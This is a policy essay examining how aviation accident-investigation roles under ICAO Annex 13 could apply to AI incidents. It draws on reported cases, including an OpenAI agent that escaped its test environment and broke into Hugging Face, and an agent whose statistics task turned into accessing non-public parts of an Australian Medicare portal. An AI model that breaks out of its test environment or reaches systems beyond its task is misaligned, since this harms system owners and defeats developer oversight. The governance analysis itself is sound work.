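**Training.** The place of training is the least practical of the four. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the behaviour behind the break-in emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI learned this by investigating, so a rule that gave the lead to the state where the failure entered the model could not be applied until the investigation was over. The Überlingen collision illustrates the same defect.

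OpenAI also attributed the break-in to a failure of security as much as of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends. The alignment failure arose while OpenAI was developing its models, and the security failure was in the test environment the agents escaped from. Even with a full explanation, investigators would have to locate both failures, and the models may have been trained in data centres in more than one country.

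### Ten countries in one hour

Suppose an AI agent does equal damage to a hospital computer system in each of ten countries within an hour. The agent runs in an eleventh country, on the instruction of a company in a twelfth, and uses a model from a developer in a thirteenth.

If the place of harm decides, there are ten States of Occurrence. Under paragraph 5.1, each would have a duty to open an investigation and a right to lead it. Each would have only its own hospital's logs, about a tenth of the victims' combined information, and all ten would ask the same developer for the same records. The obvious tie-breakers help little. The damage is equal, so its size cannot determine which state leads. The attacks might be only seconds apart, so giving the lead to the country the agent reached first would be arbitrary.

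If the state of occurrence is where the AI system was run, instructed or trained, there may be just one lead state, but no hospital in that country will have lost anything. That state may have the best access to the evidence, but it may also have the most to lose from a report that blames one of its own companies, and ten other countries would have to rely on it to investigate in good faith.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a partial precedent from aviation. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, both after the same flight-control software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Annex 13 treats these as two accidents, so Indonesia led one investigation and Ethiopia the other, and the United States took part in both as the state of design and manufacture. One could likewise divide the hospital attack into ten incidents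 with ten lead states.

That would keep every investigation close to its victims. It would also repeat the most difficult part, the study of the model, ten times, and the investigators might reach ten different explanations of one event. In the MAX case, each country at least had its own wreckage and recorders, from which it could reconstruct the flight without waiting for Boeing. A hospital's logs record what the agent did to the hospital's computers, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning.

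### How lawyers place an act that crosses borders

Since long before computers, courts have had to decide where an act occurred when it began in one country and ended in another. International law gives them three main tools.

Subjective territoriality lets a state apply its law to an act that begins on its territory and ends abroad. The classic statement is the draft convention on criminal jurisdiction that scholars at Harvard Law School published in 1935. It would let a state prosecute any crime committed wholly or partly within its territory. Under this principle, the United States could treat the Medicare access as an American event if OpenAI set the task or ran the model there.

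The standard objection is that a very small part of an act may be enough to give a country a claim. In 2013 a federal court in New York let a bribery case against former executives of Magyar Telekom, a Hungarian telephone company, go ahead partly because their emails had passed through or been stored on American servers. AI requests also pass through servers in countries with no other connection to the event, so by the same reasoning, almost any country with a large data centre could have a claim.

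Objective territoriality lets a state apply its law to an act that begins abroad but is completed on its territory. The leading authority is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French steamer had struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. The court allowed Turkey to prosecute the French officer on watch because his negligence had taken effect on the Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. Australia could similarly argue that the Medicare access happened in Australia, since the agent ran its commands on an Australian government system.

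Critics object that a careless person cannot know whose law will apply. The French officer in *Lotus* had not aimed at Turkey, just as OpenAI had not aimed its model at the non-public parts of an Australian website. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. States later rejected the result for ship collisions in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas and then the Law of the Sea Convention, which allow only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state to prosecute.

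The effects doctrine goes further by letting a state claim jurisdiction over an act that took place entirely elsewhere. It is usually traced to *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, which an American appeals court decided in 1945. Foreign aluminium producers had agreed quotas abroad. Judge Learned Hand held that American competition law covered the agreement if the producers meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did. By analogy, if an AI agent disabled a foreign platform, a country whose companies lost business as a result could claim the incident even if the agent never touched a computer on its territory.

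Critics of the doctrine object that in a connected economy almost everything has effects almost everywhere. Courts have tried to limit the doctrine. In its 2017 *Intel* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted jurisdiction over foreign conduct whose effects in the Union are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Governments have also resisted the doctrine, sometimes by withholding evidence. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 lets a minister forbid people in Britain to give documents to foreign courts and authorities.

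A similar question has arisen in European civil law. In 1976 the Court of Justice heard a case against a French mining company that had discharged salt into the Rhine and damaged a Dutch grower's plants downstream. The treaty allowed a lawsuit in "the place where the harmful event occurred". The court held that this phrase covered both the place of the discharge and the place of the damage, and that the person suing could choose between them.

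All of these tools allow several states to claim the same event. That is workable for prosecutors and competition authorities, since two governments can each fine the same cartel. But a rule for choosing a lead state has to identify a single state, and territoriality was never designed to do that. The *Lotus* judgment also separated the power to apply a law from the power to enforce it, holding that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Australia may therefore be entitled to treat the Medicare access as an Australian event, but that would not entitle its investigators to enter an American data centre.

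### Aircraft that someone flies from another country

Annex 13 already covers one kind of machine that is controlled from elsewhere, the unmanned aircraft. ICAO changed its definition of an accident to include these aircraft in 2010. The fuller rules in Amendment 19 apply from 26 November 2026 and cover remotely piloted aircraft that have a certificate under ICAO's airworthiness standards, fly under an operator authorisation for international operations, or both. These rules exclude most small drones, although a state may still investigate an accident involving one if it expects to learn something.

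ICAO describes a remotely piloted aircraft as part of a system. The other parts are the remote pilot station, which contains the pilot's equipment, and the data link between the two, called the C2 Link. A note to paragraph 5.6 counts all three as relevant material, along with any associated recordings and documents. The lead state's investigator should therefore have the same unhampered access to the pilot's equipment as to the wreckage.

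ICAO did not change the definition of the State of Occurrence or create a role for the country where the remote pilot station is located. If a pilot in Portugal remotely flies a cargo aircraft that crashes in Morocco, Morocco leads the investigation. Portugal has a role only if it qualifies on other grounds, such as being the State of the Operator.

ICAO therefore extended the list of evidence across the border but kept the point of impact as the place of the accident, since the aircraft still comes down in a particular place. Morocco's investigator has "unrestricted control" of the relevant material, but the station is in Portugal, and only Portuguese authorities can compel access to it. Morocco has to rely on Portugal's duty to provide the information it holds and to ensure that investigations have access to the evidence. The extended list is also in a note, and notes are not part of the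 binding standards. The standard itself refers only to "all relevant material".

For AI, the amendment supports a definition based on harm. The agent in the Medicare incident resembles the remotely piloted aircraft, OpenAI's computers resemble the pilot station, and the portal is the point of impact. On that reading, Australia would lead the investigation and be entitled to see OpenAI's records as evidence. An important weakness of the comparison is that investigators can learn a good deal about a crashed drone from its wreckage in Morocco, whereas the model was never in Australia and the agent left only traces of its activity there.

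### Where a serious incident occurs under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal rule on where an AI incident happens. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authorities of the member states "where that incident occurred". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include many that employers use to choose staff.

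The Act does not explain "occurred", and its definition of a serious incident makes the word ambiguous. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. On a strict reading, the incident is the malfunction and the harm is its result, so the incident would occur where the system malfunctioned. But a report to that state's authorities might do little for people in the state where the harm happened.

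The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation in September 2025, does not resolve the ambiguity, but it adds a fallback. If the provider does not know the exact location, "it is the business location of the deployer that counts". When a location is uncertain, Annex 13 turns first to the State of Registry, whereas the Commission's draft goes straight to the equivalent of the State of the Operator.

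An advantage of the fallback is that a provider normally knows who its customers are. In the recruitment example, the report would go to the Dutch authorities, who could at least question the agency. Kenya would receive no report, because providers are required to report only to authorities in member states. The fallback also does not help if the deployer is based outside the EU.

The Act has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for harm in several member states. It means an act or omission that breaks Union law protecting individuals and meets one of two tests. The first is met if the act harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than those where it originated or took place, where the provider is based and, if the deployer committed it, where the deployer is established. The second is met if the same operator causes harm with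 common features in at least three member states at the same time. The drafters thus saw that an act may originate in one state, involve companies in others and do harm in several more, but they did not mention where the computers are.

In practice, a provider has two days to report a serious incident that is also a widespread infringement, compared with the usual maximum of fifteen. The draft describes collective interests as interests that a group of people shares, such as public health, the environment and democratic institutions. If the ten hospitals in the thought experiment were all in the EU and the agent counted as a high-risk system, the provider would probably have to report to ten authorities within two days. Each authority would have to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and would also have to notify the Commission.

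The draft does not settle which authority leads. Its section on the Commission's role is a single unfinished line about informing other authorities and an alert system. It may be unfair to expect more, since Article 73 is a reporting rule and a report can go to several authorities at once. The EU has therefore loosely defined where an incident happens without having to choose one place when several qualify.

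The rule is also not yet in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the notice announcing the draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the duty through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The page still lists the guidance as a draft.

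Article 73 would not have covered the 2026 incidents in any case, because they involved general-purpose models rather than high-risk systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Because one central office receives the reports, the place of the incident matters much less. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under these rules and notes that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers think the Act's research exemption exempts testing. Even with a central office, the Commission has still raised the place of harm in its questions to both companies.

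### Whether any place still holds the evidence

The country where an aircraft's wreckage lies controls who sees it, but the evidence of an AI incident is divided from the start among the victim, the developer or deployer, and perhaps a cloud company. In the Hugging Face case, the owner of the hijacked test environment may also have had some of the evidence.

If an incident occurs where the harm is done, the lead state gets the victim's logs, which show what reached the victim's systems. In the Medicare incident, those logs were enough to confirm the weakness in the portal, but not to explain why a request for statistics had turned into an intrusion. Defining occurrence by where the computing took place gives the lead state power over the machines, but the useful records may be on other machines by the time anyone asks for them. METR's researchers needed OpenAI's permission to read the transcripts,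 wherever the computers were.

Defining the place of an AI incident as where the instruction was given or where the model was trained brings the investigation closer to the evidence only if the company that keeps the records is also there. In that case, the state can reach the evidence because of the company's location. A rule that openly gave the lead to the developer's or deployer's home state would secure the same evidence with less argument, but it would no longer be a rule about where the incident occurred. No single definition of the place of an AI incident seems to match the crash site in aviation, which quickly identifies one state and gives it most of what it needs.

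The state where the harm happens still has the best claim to the name "State of Occurrence". Officials can usually establish where the harm happened without knowing its cause, this definition matches how ICAO treats remotely piloted aircraft, and it gives a voice to the people with the strongest reason to want an answer. Its weaknesses are that one incident may have ten such states and that they depend on someone else's records. The second weakness is easier to fix with digital records than with wreckage, because a company can give all ten governments identical copies of a log.

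Paragraph 5.3 makes the State of Registry responsible for any accident that cannot definitely be placed in a state's territory. Whether most AI incidents would fall under this rule depends on how "place" is defined. If it means the place of computing, then on the public record all four incidents of 2026 would qualify. If it means the place of harm, the Medicare incident would not qualify, since the harm was definitely in Australia. The attack on ten hospitals would not qualify either, because all ten locations are known, and paragraph 5.3 has no rule for an event that happens in several places.

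Extending the paragraph to incidents whose location is merely undisclosed would create a bad incentive. Nobody knows where an aircraft lost over the ocean is, but a developer can usually find out where its model ran. If an unestablished location moved the lead away from the state where the computers stood, the developer could influence which state investigates by withholding the location. The paragraph also depends on the aircraft being registered in one state, which is true wherever it comes down.

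## State of Registry: whether an AI system has a nationality

### What registration does for an aircraft

An aircraft that flies internationally carries marks showing which state registered it, such as G for Britain or N for the United States. These marks stay the same wherever the aircraft goes, so Annex 13 can give the investigation to the State of Registry when an accident has no clear territory. A State of Registry looks useful for AI systems for the same reason, since their location is often unknown.

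Registration gives an aircraft only one nationality at a time, though an owner may move it to another country's register. The Canadian Bar Association's *Unlawful Seizure*, an article on Russia's treatment of leased aircraft, calls this rule fundamental to international aviation.

Registration also makes a state accountable for the aircraft's airworthiness and safe operation, according to Bermuda's aviation authority, the BCAA (2025). The state can ground the aircraft by withdrawing its certificate of airworthiness.

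Finally, registration determines which state investigates when an accident happens outside any state's territory. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board, probably over the southern Indian Ocean, and Malaysia led the investigation as State of Registry. Its investigators reported in 2018 that they could not determine the cause because nobody had found the main wreckage or the recorders.

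### When another country's airline flies the aircraft

Leasing can leave an aircraft registered in one state while people in another fly and maintain it. In a study of liberalised air transport, ICAO (2005) warned that some leased aircraft rarely or never return to the State of Registry, which makes it hard for that state to check their airworthiness.

Under paragraph 2.2 of Annex 13, the rules on the State of the Operator apply only if the aircraft is leased, chartered or interchanged, the operator's state is not also the State of Registry, and the operator's state carries out at least some of the registry state's functions under the Annex. On a literal reading, the operator's state has a role because it has taken over some of those functions.

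Attachment A to the Annex gives guidance on these cases, and Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, reprints it in its *Guidance Material to JCAR Part 13* (2024). Responsibility for airworthiness may rest with either state or be split between them, and sometimes the airline keeps the maintenance records under a system specified by the State of Registry. The attachment also softens the fallback rule by saying that, if nobody can place the accident in another state's territory, the State of the Operator should consult the State of Registry and accept full or partial responsibility for the investigation.

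ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980) added Article 83 bis to the Chicago Convention. The article, in force since 1997, lets the State of Registry formally transfer its duties on the rules of the air, radio equipment, airworthiness certificates and crew licences to the operator's state, after which it is no longer responsible for them. Other states that have accepted the article must recognise the transfer once the agreement has been registered with ICAO and published, or once one of the two states has told them about it directly.

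Vaugeois's presentation for ICAO, *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements* (2026), counts 182 parties to Article 83 bis and stresses that it provides for the transfer of duties, not their delegation. ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015) explains that even after states join, duties stay with the State of Registry until two states make a specific agreement. States had notified ICAO of only 114 agreements in force by March 2005, and ICAO had registered 365 in total by October 2015.

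Article 83 bis does not list accident investigation among the duties a state can transfer. A state that has transferred everything the article allows is still the State of Registry under Annex 13, and is still the first state called on to investigate a crash on the high seas, even though another state may have been inspecting the aircraft.

The arrangement came under strain in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Hundreds of aircraft leased by Russian airlines were registered in Bermuda, a British territory. In March, Bermuda suspended their airworthiness certificates because sanctions had made it impossible to oversee the aircraft reliably. Russia put many leased aircraft on its own register while their foreign registrations were still in force. TravelDailyNews reports that ICAO's council considered the matter, since double registration casts doubt on the international validity of an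 aircraft's airworthiness certificate and radio licence.

### What AI registers record

An aircraft register lists individual machines, so two identical Boeing 787s have separate entries and may have different nationalities. An AI register could list models, services or running instances. A model is a set of weights that may exist in thousands of identical copies. A service is a product, such as a chatbot, whose provider may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. A running instance is one copy of a system working on one task, perhaps for only a few minutes.

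The EU's AI Act provides for a database of AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. The European Commission runs it, but the provider or its representative enters the data, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 71*. The European Commission's *Article 49* (2026) requires providers to register themselves and their systems before the systems go on the market or into service. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* (2026) lists the required details, beginning with the provider's name, address and contact details. Providers must also register systems in the listed categories that they have judged not to be high-risk. The Commission tried to abolish this duty, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that it survived with a simpler form.

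An entry in the EU database covers a system with a stated purpose, rather than the general-purpose model inside it. An investigator can use the entry to find out which company to contact, but it does not give the system a nationality or oblige any member state to investigate. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers wherever they are established. An American company's system therefore does not become European by being in the database. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, whom officials can question but who may hold little beyond the paperwork.

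Like the reporting duty in Article 73, the database would not have covered the models in the 2026 incidents, including the experimental one that reached the Medicare portal. An aircraft manufacturer normally has to register even a prototype before flying it.

China registers algorithms and services offered to the public in mainland China. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. Since August 2023, generative AI services that could have the same effects have needed a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, officials review a generative service before its public launch, so the filing is closer to an airworthiness certificate than the EU's entry is. But the review protects users in China.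 If a foreign company downloads a Chinese model and runs it for customers abroad, the filing gives those customers' governments no right to have China investigate.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, by Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly (2023), proposes requiring developers of the largest models to register them and give the government confidential information about them. This information would make the government better prepared to investigate. However, each register would serve one government, so several countries could register the same model.

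**Identifiers for AI agents.** In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the instance could look up information about it, and an investigator could find out whom to investigate. Users of the German wiki, for example, might have learned at once whose agents were posting. Identifiers would have been less reliable in the Hugging Face break-in, because one attached by OpenAI's own systems might not have appeared on requests sent from the hijacked test environment.

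| Register | What it lists | One nationality? | Is a state answerable for safety? | Does it supply an investigator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft register | One aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU database | A system with a stated purpose | No | No | No |
| China's filings | A public service or its algorithm | No | Partly, within China | No |
| Proposed national registers | A large model | No | Depends on the duties attached | No |
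| Proposed agent identifiers | A running instance | Only if a state issues them on that basis | No | No, but they could lead to the company |

### Copies of an open-weight model

Suppose a South Korean developer publishes a model's weights. An Indian company retrains the model on medical data, and a clinic in Brazil downloads the retrained model, which recommends a dangerous dose to a patient.

If a developer registers a model only once, in South Korea, when it publishes the weights, South Korea becomes the State of Registry for every copy in the world, though it cannot inspect or even count them. A state can ground an aircraft by withdrawing its certificate, but removing a model from a register does not stop downloaded copies from working.

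Registering each copy would be closer to aviation practice. The clinic would register its copy in Brazil, where investigators could obtain the clinic's logs. But copying a model is easy and leaves no trace that a government could routinely check, and the people most likely to misuse a copy are the least likely to register it. A cloud company could ask for a registration number before running a large model, much as airports can check an aircraft's marks, but nobody would ask for one when users run a model on their own computers.

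Retraining complicates both approaches, because a register would need a rule for when a changed model becomes a new one. That rule would also affect who counts as the builder. Registering each copy could work for hospitals, banks and other organisations that already report to regulators, but it would miss much of the use of open-weight models.

### One model on several registers

A developer that sells worldwide might have to register the same model in the EU, China and the United States. Each government would want the model on its own register because registration gives it some control over its own market. A ban on double registration, like the one in aviation, would take that control away from every government but one, so few would accept it.

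The problem is smaller if the registers only control market access. Three governments can each keep an entry without conflict until one of them has to investigate. If each entry also conferred the role of State of Registry, the fallback rule would assign the investigation to all three states. The states could avoid this by agreeing that only one entry determines nationality and treating the others as sales permits.

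Aviation also has a way for states to share the role of State of Registry. The Chicago Convention lets states set up joint airlines, and in 1967 ICAO's council allowed such an airline to register its aircraft on a non-national basis, as Goreish recounts in *The Problem of Registration and Nationality of Aircraft of International Operating Agencies*. Jordan and Iraq did this for Arab Air Cargo. A note in Annex 13 makes the participating states "jointly and severally bound" by a registry state's obligations, so each state is answerable for all of those obligations. A similar rule for AI would stop one government from excusing itself by pointing to another, but the governments would still have to agree which of them would run the investigation.

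### Registering where the duties are lightest

A developer might set up a subsidiary in a country with few AI rules, transfer the weights to it and register the model there, without moving its engineers or computers. Shipowners have done much the same for decades by using flags of convenience, the flags of countries where the ship's owner is not based.

At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest ship registers, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Ships on these three registers had a combined capacity of 1,115 million deadweight tons, about 45% of the world total. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. Greek companies owned ships with a capacity of 397 million tons, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

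Open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships, are not necessarily lax. The International Chamber of Shipping scores flag states on 19 criteria, including their ships' record in port inspections. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had no more than one potential negative mark. The Chamber represents shipowners, so it may judge these registers kindly. However, RUSI's *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform* finds that ships carrying sanctioned cargo often switch flags to avoid scrutiny, and that the practice peaked in 2025.

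Some ships have no real flag state. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) reports that 529 ships falsely flew a country's flag in the year to April 2026. This is fraud rather than the choice of a lenient register, but an AI register that did not check its entries would invite similar fraud.

Flag states have a poor record on investigations. They must report to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) on very serious casualties, which involve a death, the loss of a ship or severe pollution. The IMO received 1,276 reports for 2,029 such casualties between 2010 and 2019, or 63%, according to Lloyd's List's *Casualty reporting falling short of targets*. Only 26% of those reports arrived within a year. INTERCARGO's *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2025* found that reports on lost bulk carriers took an average of 25.5 months to appear.

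Flags of convenience do not fully explain the missing reports. Indonesia, which is not known as an open register, had the most missing reports for 2017 to 2020, with 16 to Panama's 13. The Marshall Islands, which is an open register, published a comprehensive report on the *Stellar Daisy* two years after the ship sank. Lloyd's List mentions lack of resources, language barriers and legal disputes among the causes of delay.

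A lenient AI register would let a developer choose which state investigates when no other state can, although the developer would still be subject to the EU's rules, which apply wherever the provider is based. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, which is meant to prevent such choices, but it does not define the link. An AI treaty could define it as the developer's principal place of business. That would stop developers from choosing their register, but it would also make the State of Registry the same as the home state.

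### Whether a register should supply the fallback investigator

The case for an AI register is that governments would know before an incident which state had to investigate if no other state did. They would not first need to find out where the model was running. The responsible state would also have a reason to hire specialists and collect technical information in advance.

The main objection is that registration gives a state neither evidence nor expertise. The bulk carrier *Wakashio* ran aground off Mauritius in July 2020 and spilled more than 1,000 tonnes of fuel. Panama, its flag state, released preliminary findings two months later. When Lloyd's List reported on the case in 2021, Panama was still trying to get the ship's voyage recorder and official documents from the police. An AI registry state could face the same problem if the developer kept its logs in another country.

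Supporters could reply that registration can create evidence, as certification does in aviation. As a condition of registration, a state could require developers to keep activity logs for a fixed period, preserve each version of a model and hand over both on request. But the state needs legal power over the developer to enforce these conditions. If the developer's only presence there is a subsidiary with no staff, the state may be able to do little more than strike the model off its register.

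The fallback rule in Annex 13 lets the State of Registry delegate the investigation, so a small country that lacked expertise could pass an AI case to one with better laboratories. Delegation would not solve the problem of access, since the second country would still depend on the evidence that the first could obtain or the developer chose to provide.

A fallback register therefore makes sense only if it assigns each model to a state that can compel the developer to produce records. For a large company, that will usually be its home state, so the register adds little to a rule that names the home state directly. The register could add more for open-weight models whose users are hard to trace, but these are also the hardest models to register.

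A more modest register could still give governments a contact and a list of a model's versions. Even that would not have helped Services Australia before OpenAI's email arrived, because the agency did not yet know there was anything to look up.

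## States of the Operator, Design and Manufacture: who runs and who builds an AI system

Three of the five roles in Annex 13 depend on companies (the operator, the designer and the manufacturer) rather than on a place or a register. These roles look easier to fill for AI, because officials can often find out which companies built and used a system even when they cannot tell where it was running.

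### The simple mapping

ICAO defines an operator as a person or organisation "engaged in or offering to engage in an aircraft operation". The closest equivalent in AI is the deployer. The developer corresponds to the designer, because every copy of an AI model has the same weights, much as all aircraft of one model share a type design.

Manufacturing is harder to match to AI, because a model can be copied at almost no cost and without a factory. But the Annex's test is final assembly, and many AI products are assembled by a company that combines a model with instructions, data and software tools and sells the result.

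In the recruitment example, suppose the Dutch agency bought its screening tool from a Danish software company, which had built it on the American model. The Netherlands is the State of the Operator, Denmark the State of Manufacture and the United States the State of Design. The mapping works well here because each company knows something the other two do not. The agency knows whether its recruiters checked the tool's rejections. The Danish company knows what instructions it gave the model, and the American developer knows how it trained and tested the model.

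Distinguishing design from assembly also helps investigators decide whom to warn. If the model itself undervalues Kenyan nursing qualifications, any product that uses it may do the same. If the Danish company told the model to reject applicants without a European address, the problem affects only that company's customers.

Paragraph 5.17 of Annex 13 requires the State of Registry and the State of the Operator to supply, on request, relevant information on any organisation that may have influenced the aircraft's operation, even indirectly. A similar rule for AI would be useful in such a case because it would oblige the Netherlands to answer questions about the agency's consultants and suppliers as well as the agency itself.

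| Case | Operator | Designer | Final assembler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | Dutch agency | American developer | Danish software company |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, as far as is known |
| Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model | The customer, or Cursor for its own use | Moonshot AI (China) and Cursor (United States) | Cursor |
| Open-weight medical model | Brazilian clinic | South Korean developer and Indian company | The clinic, if it set up the software itself |

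### When the developer also runs the system

An aircraft manufacturer delivers an airliner to the airline that will fly it, but an AI developer that offers its model over the internet keeps the model and runs it on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can monitor the traffic, cut off a customer or replace the model overnight. It therefore takes part in every use, although the agency using the tool decides what the tool is for.

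Either company could therefore be the operator, and people use the word "deployer" for both. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI systems in use, describes the deployer as the party that runs the model and returns its answers, which in the recruitment example would be the American developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so the agency is the deployer.

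The EU's definition seems better for an investigation. The agency can explain why it used the tool on nurses and what checks it made, and a cloud company does not become an operator merely by supplying computers. But some of the best records of the event then belong to the designer. An AI developer may have the only record of what its model did, whereas an aircraft designer rarely has the only record of a flight that ends in an accident. An AI rule would therefore need to require the State of Design to hand over operating records as well as design documents.

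When a laboratory tests its own agents, one company is the operator, designer and manufacturer. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI had trained the model, set it the task and, as far as is known, connected it to its tools, so the United States would be the State of the Operator, of Design and of Manufacture.

In aviation, a manufacturer that flies its own prototype is also both builder and operator, and Annex 13 covers this case because it lets one state hold several roles. But when one company does both, the investigation loses a second point of view. After an airline crash, the airline and the manufacturer each have their own records and a reason to point out the other's mistakes. In the Medicare case, no second company knew enough about the model to contradict OpenAI.

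### One model with two designers

A company can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on new data. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this only after users had spotted references to Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute (the total amount of calculation) behind the finished model went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

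In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor used Kimi through a third company, Fireworks AI, which hosts both the training and running of models. If Composer 2 deleted a hospital's files, China and the United States would each have a good claim to be the State of Design. An investigator who looked only at the product's name in March might have missed China's involvement.

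The EU has tried to settle when a company that changes a model becomes responsible for it. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, a company that adapts a model already on the market (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm.

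As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. If a company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

By Robinson's figures, Cursor used about three times as much compute as went into training the base model, which is nine times the threshold. For the later Composer 2.5, built on the same base, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute budget went into additional training. If that budget includes the base model's training, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as the original training did. Under the EU's rule, Cursor would therefore be the provider of a new model,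 assuming that a coding model counts as general-purpose. The Commission had expected few modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that when a company modifies a model enough to take on duties of its own, the original developer may have duties too. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the modifier's duties cover only the modification. Similarly, a supplemental type certificate in aviation makes a company responsible for its change to an existing aircraft design but not for the whole design. Annex 13 gives that company's state no role of its own. For AI, it would be better to admit both companies' states to the investigation as design states, since investigators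 may not know at first whether a fault came from the original training or the later modification.

Compute is a poor guide to which company caused an incident. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls outside it may survive. A company might remove those safeguards with 1% of the original compute, far below the EU's threshold, and still be the main reason the model caused harm. The Commission could still call such a change significant, because the threshold is only indicative. A rule about participation could use a much lower threshold than the EU's, because inviting another government to an investigation is much less burdensome than imposing legal duties on a company.

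The threshold also applies only to changes made by other companies. Orrick explains that when the original provider trains its own model further, it remains the same model, however much compute is used. Further training therefore doesn't change which state holds the design role, though investigators would still need to know which version was running. Cursor is now training new models from scratch, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so a future Composer might have no Chinese designer.

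For high-risk systems, a deployer can also become a provider under the AI Act if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the Dutch agency turned a general chatbot into a screening tool, it could become a provider without training anything. An airline, by contrast, does not become an aircraft's designer by flying it for a new purpose. For an investigation, it would make more sense to treat the agency as operator and assembler and leave the design role with the developer.

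### Agents built from parts made in several countries

Suppose a company in Singapore sells an agent that pays business invoices. The agent uses an American model, a web browsing tool from Israel and instructions that a contractor wrote in India. A Polish manufacturer buys the agent, which then reads a forged web page and pays a criminal €2 million.

Final assembly suggests that Singapore is the State of Manufacture, and Poland is the State of the Operator. The United States might be the State of Design because of the model, but Singapore could also claim that role because the Singaporean company decided how the agent as a whole would work. That decision may have mattered as much as the choice of model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a common view that the software around a model, known as its harness, is becoming as important as the model. Ansari similarly argues that an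 agent's capability comes from this software as much as from the model.

Under the notes to paragraphs 5.18 and 5.22 of Annex 13, the state that designed or made an engine or other major component may ask to take part in an investigation, and the state leading the investigation may invite it. On this model, Singapore would be the state of design and manufacture for the whole agent, and the United States and Israel could take part as states that designed or made its components.

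The notes are useful, but they are not binding standards, and a component state that asks to take part can be refused. ICAO's text is also a little awkward about engines, because its definition of the State of Manufacture includes the state where the engine was assembled, while the note suggests that the engine maker's state has to ask. Making an AI developer's state ask would be risky, because the model may be the part that investigators understand least. The model's State of Design should probably have a full right to take part, with the notes covering only states whose companies make tools and other parts.

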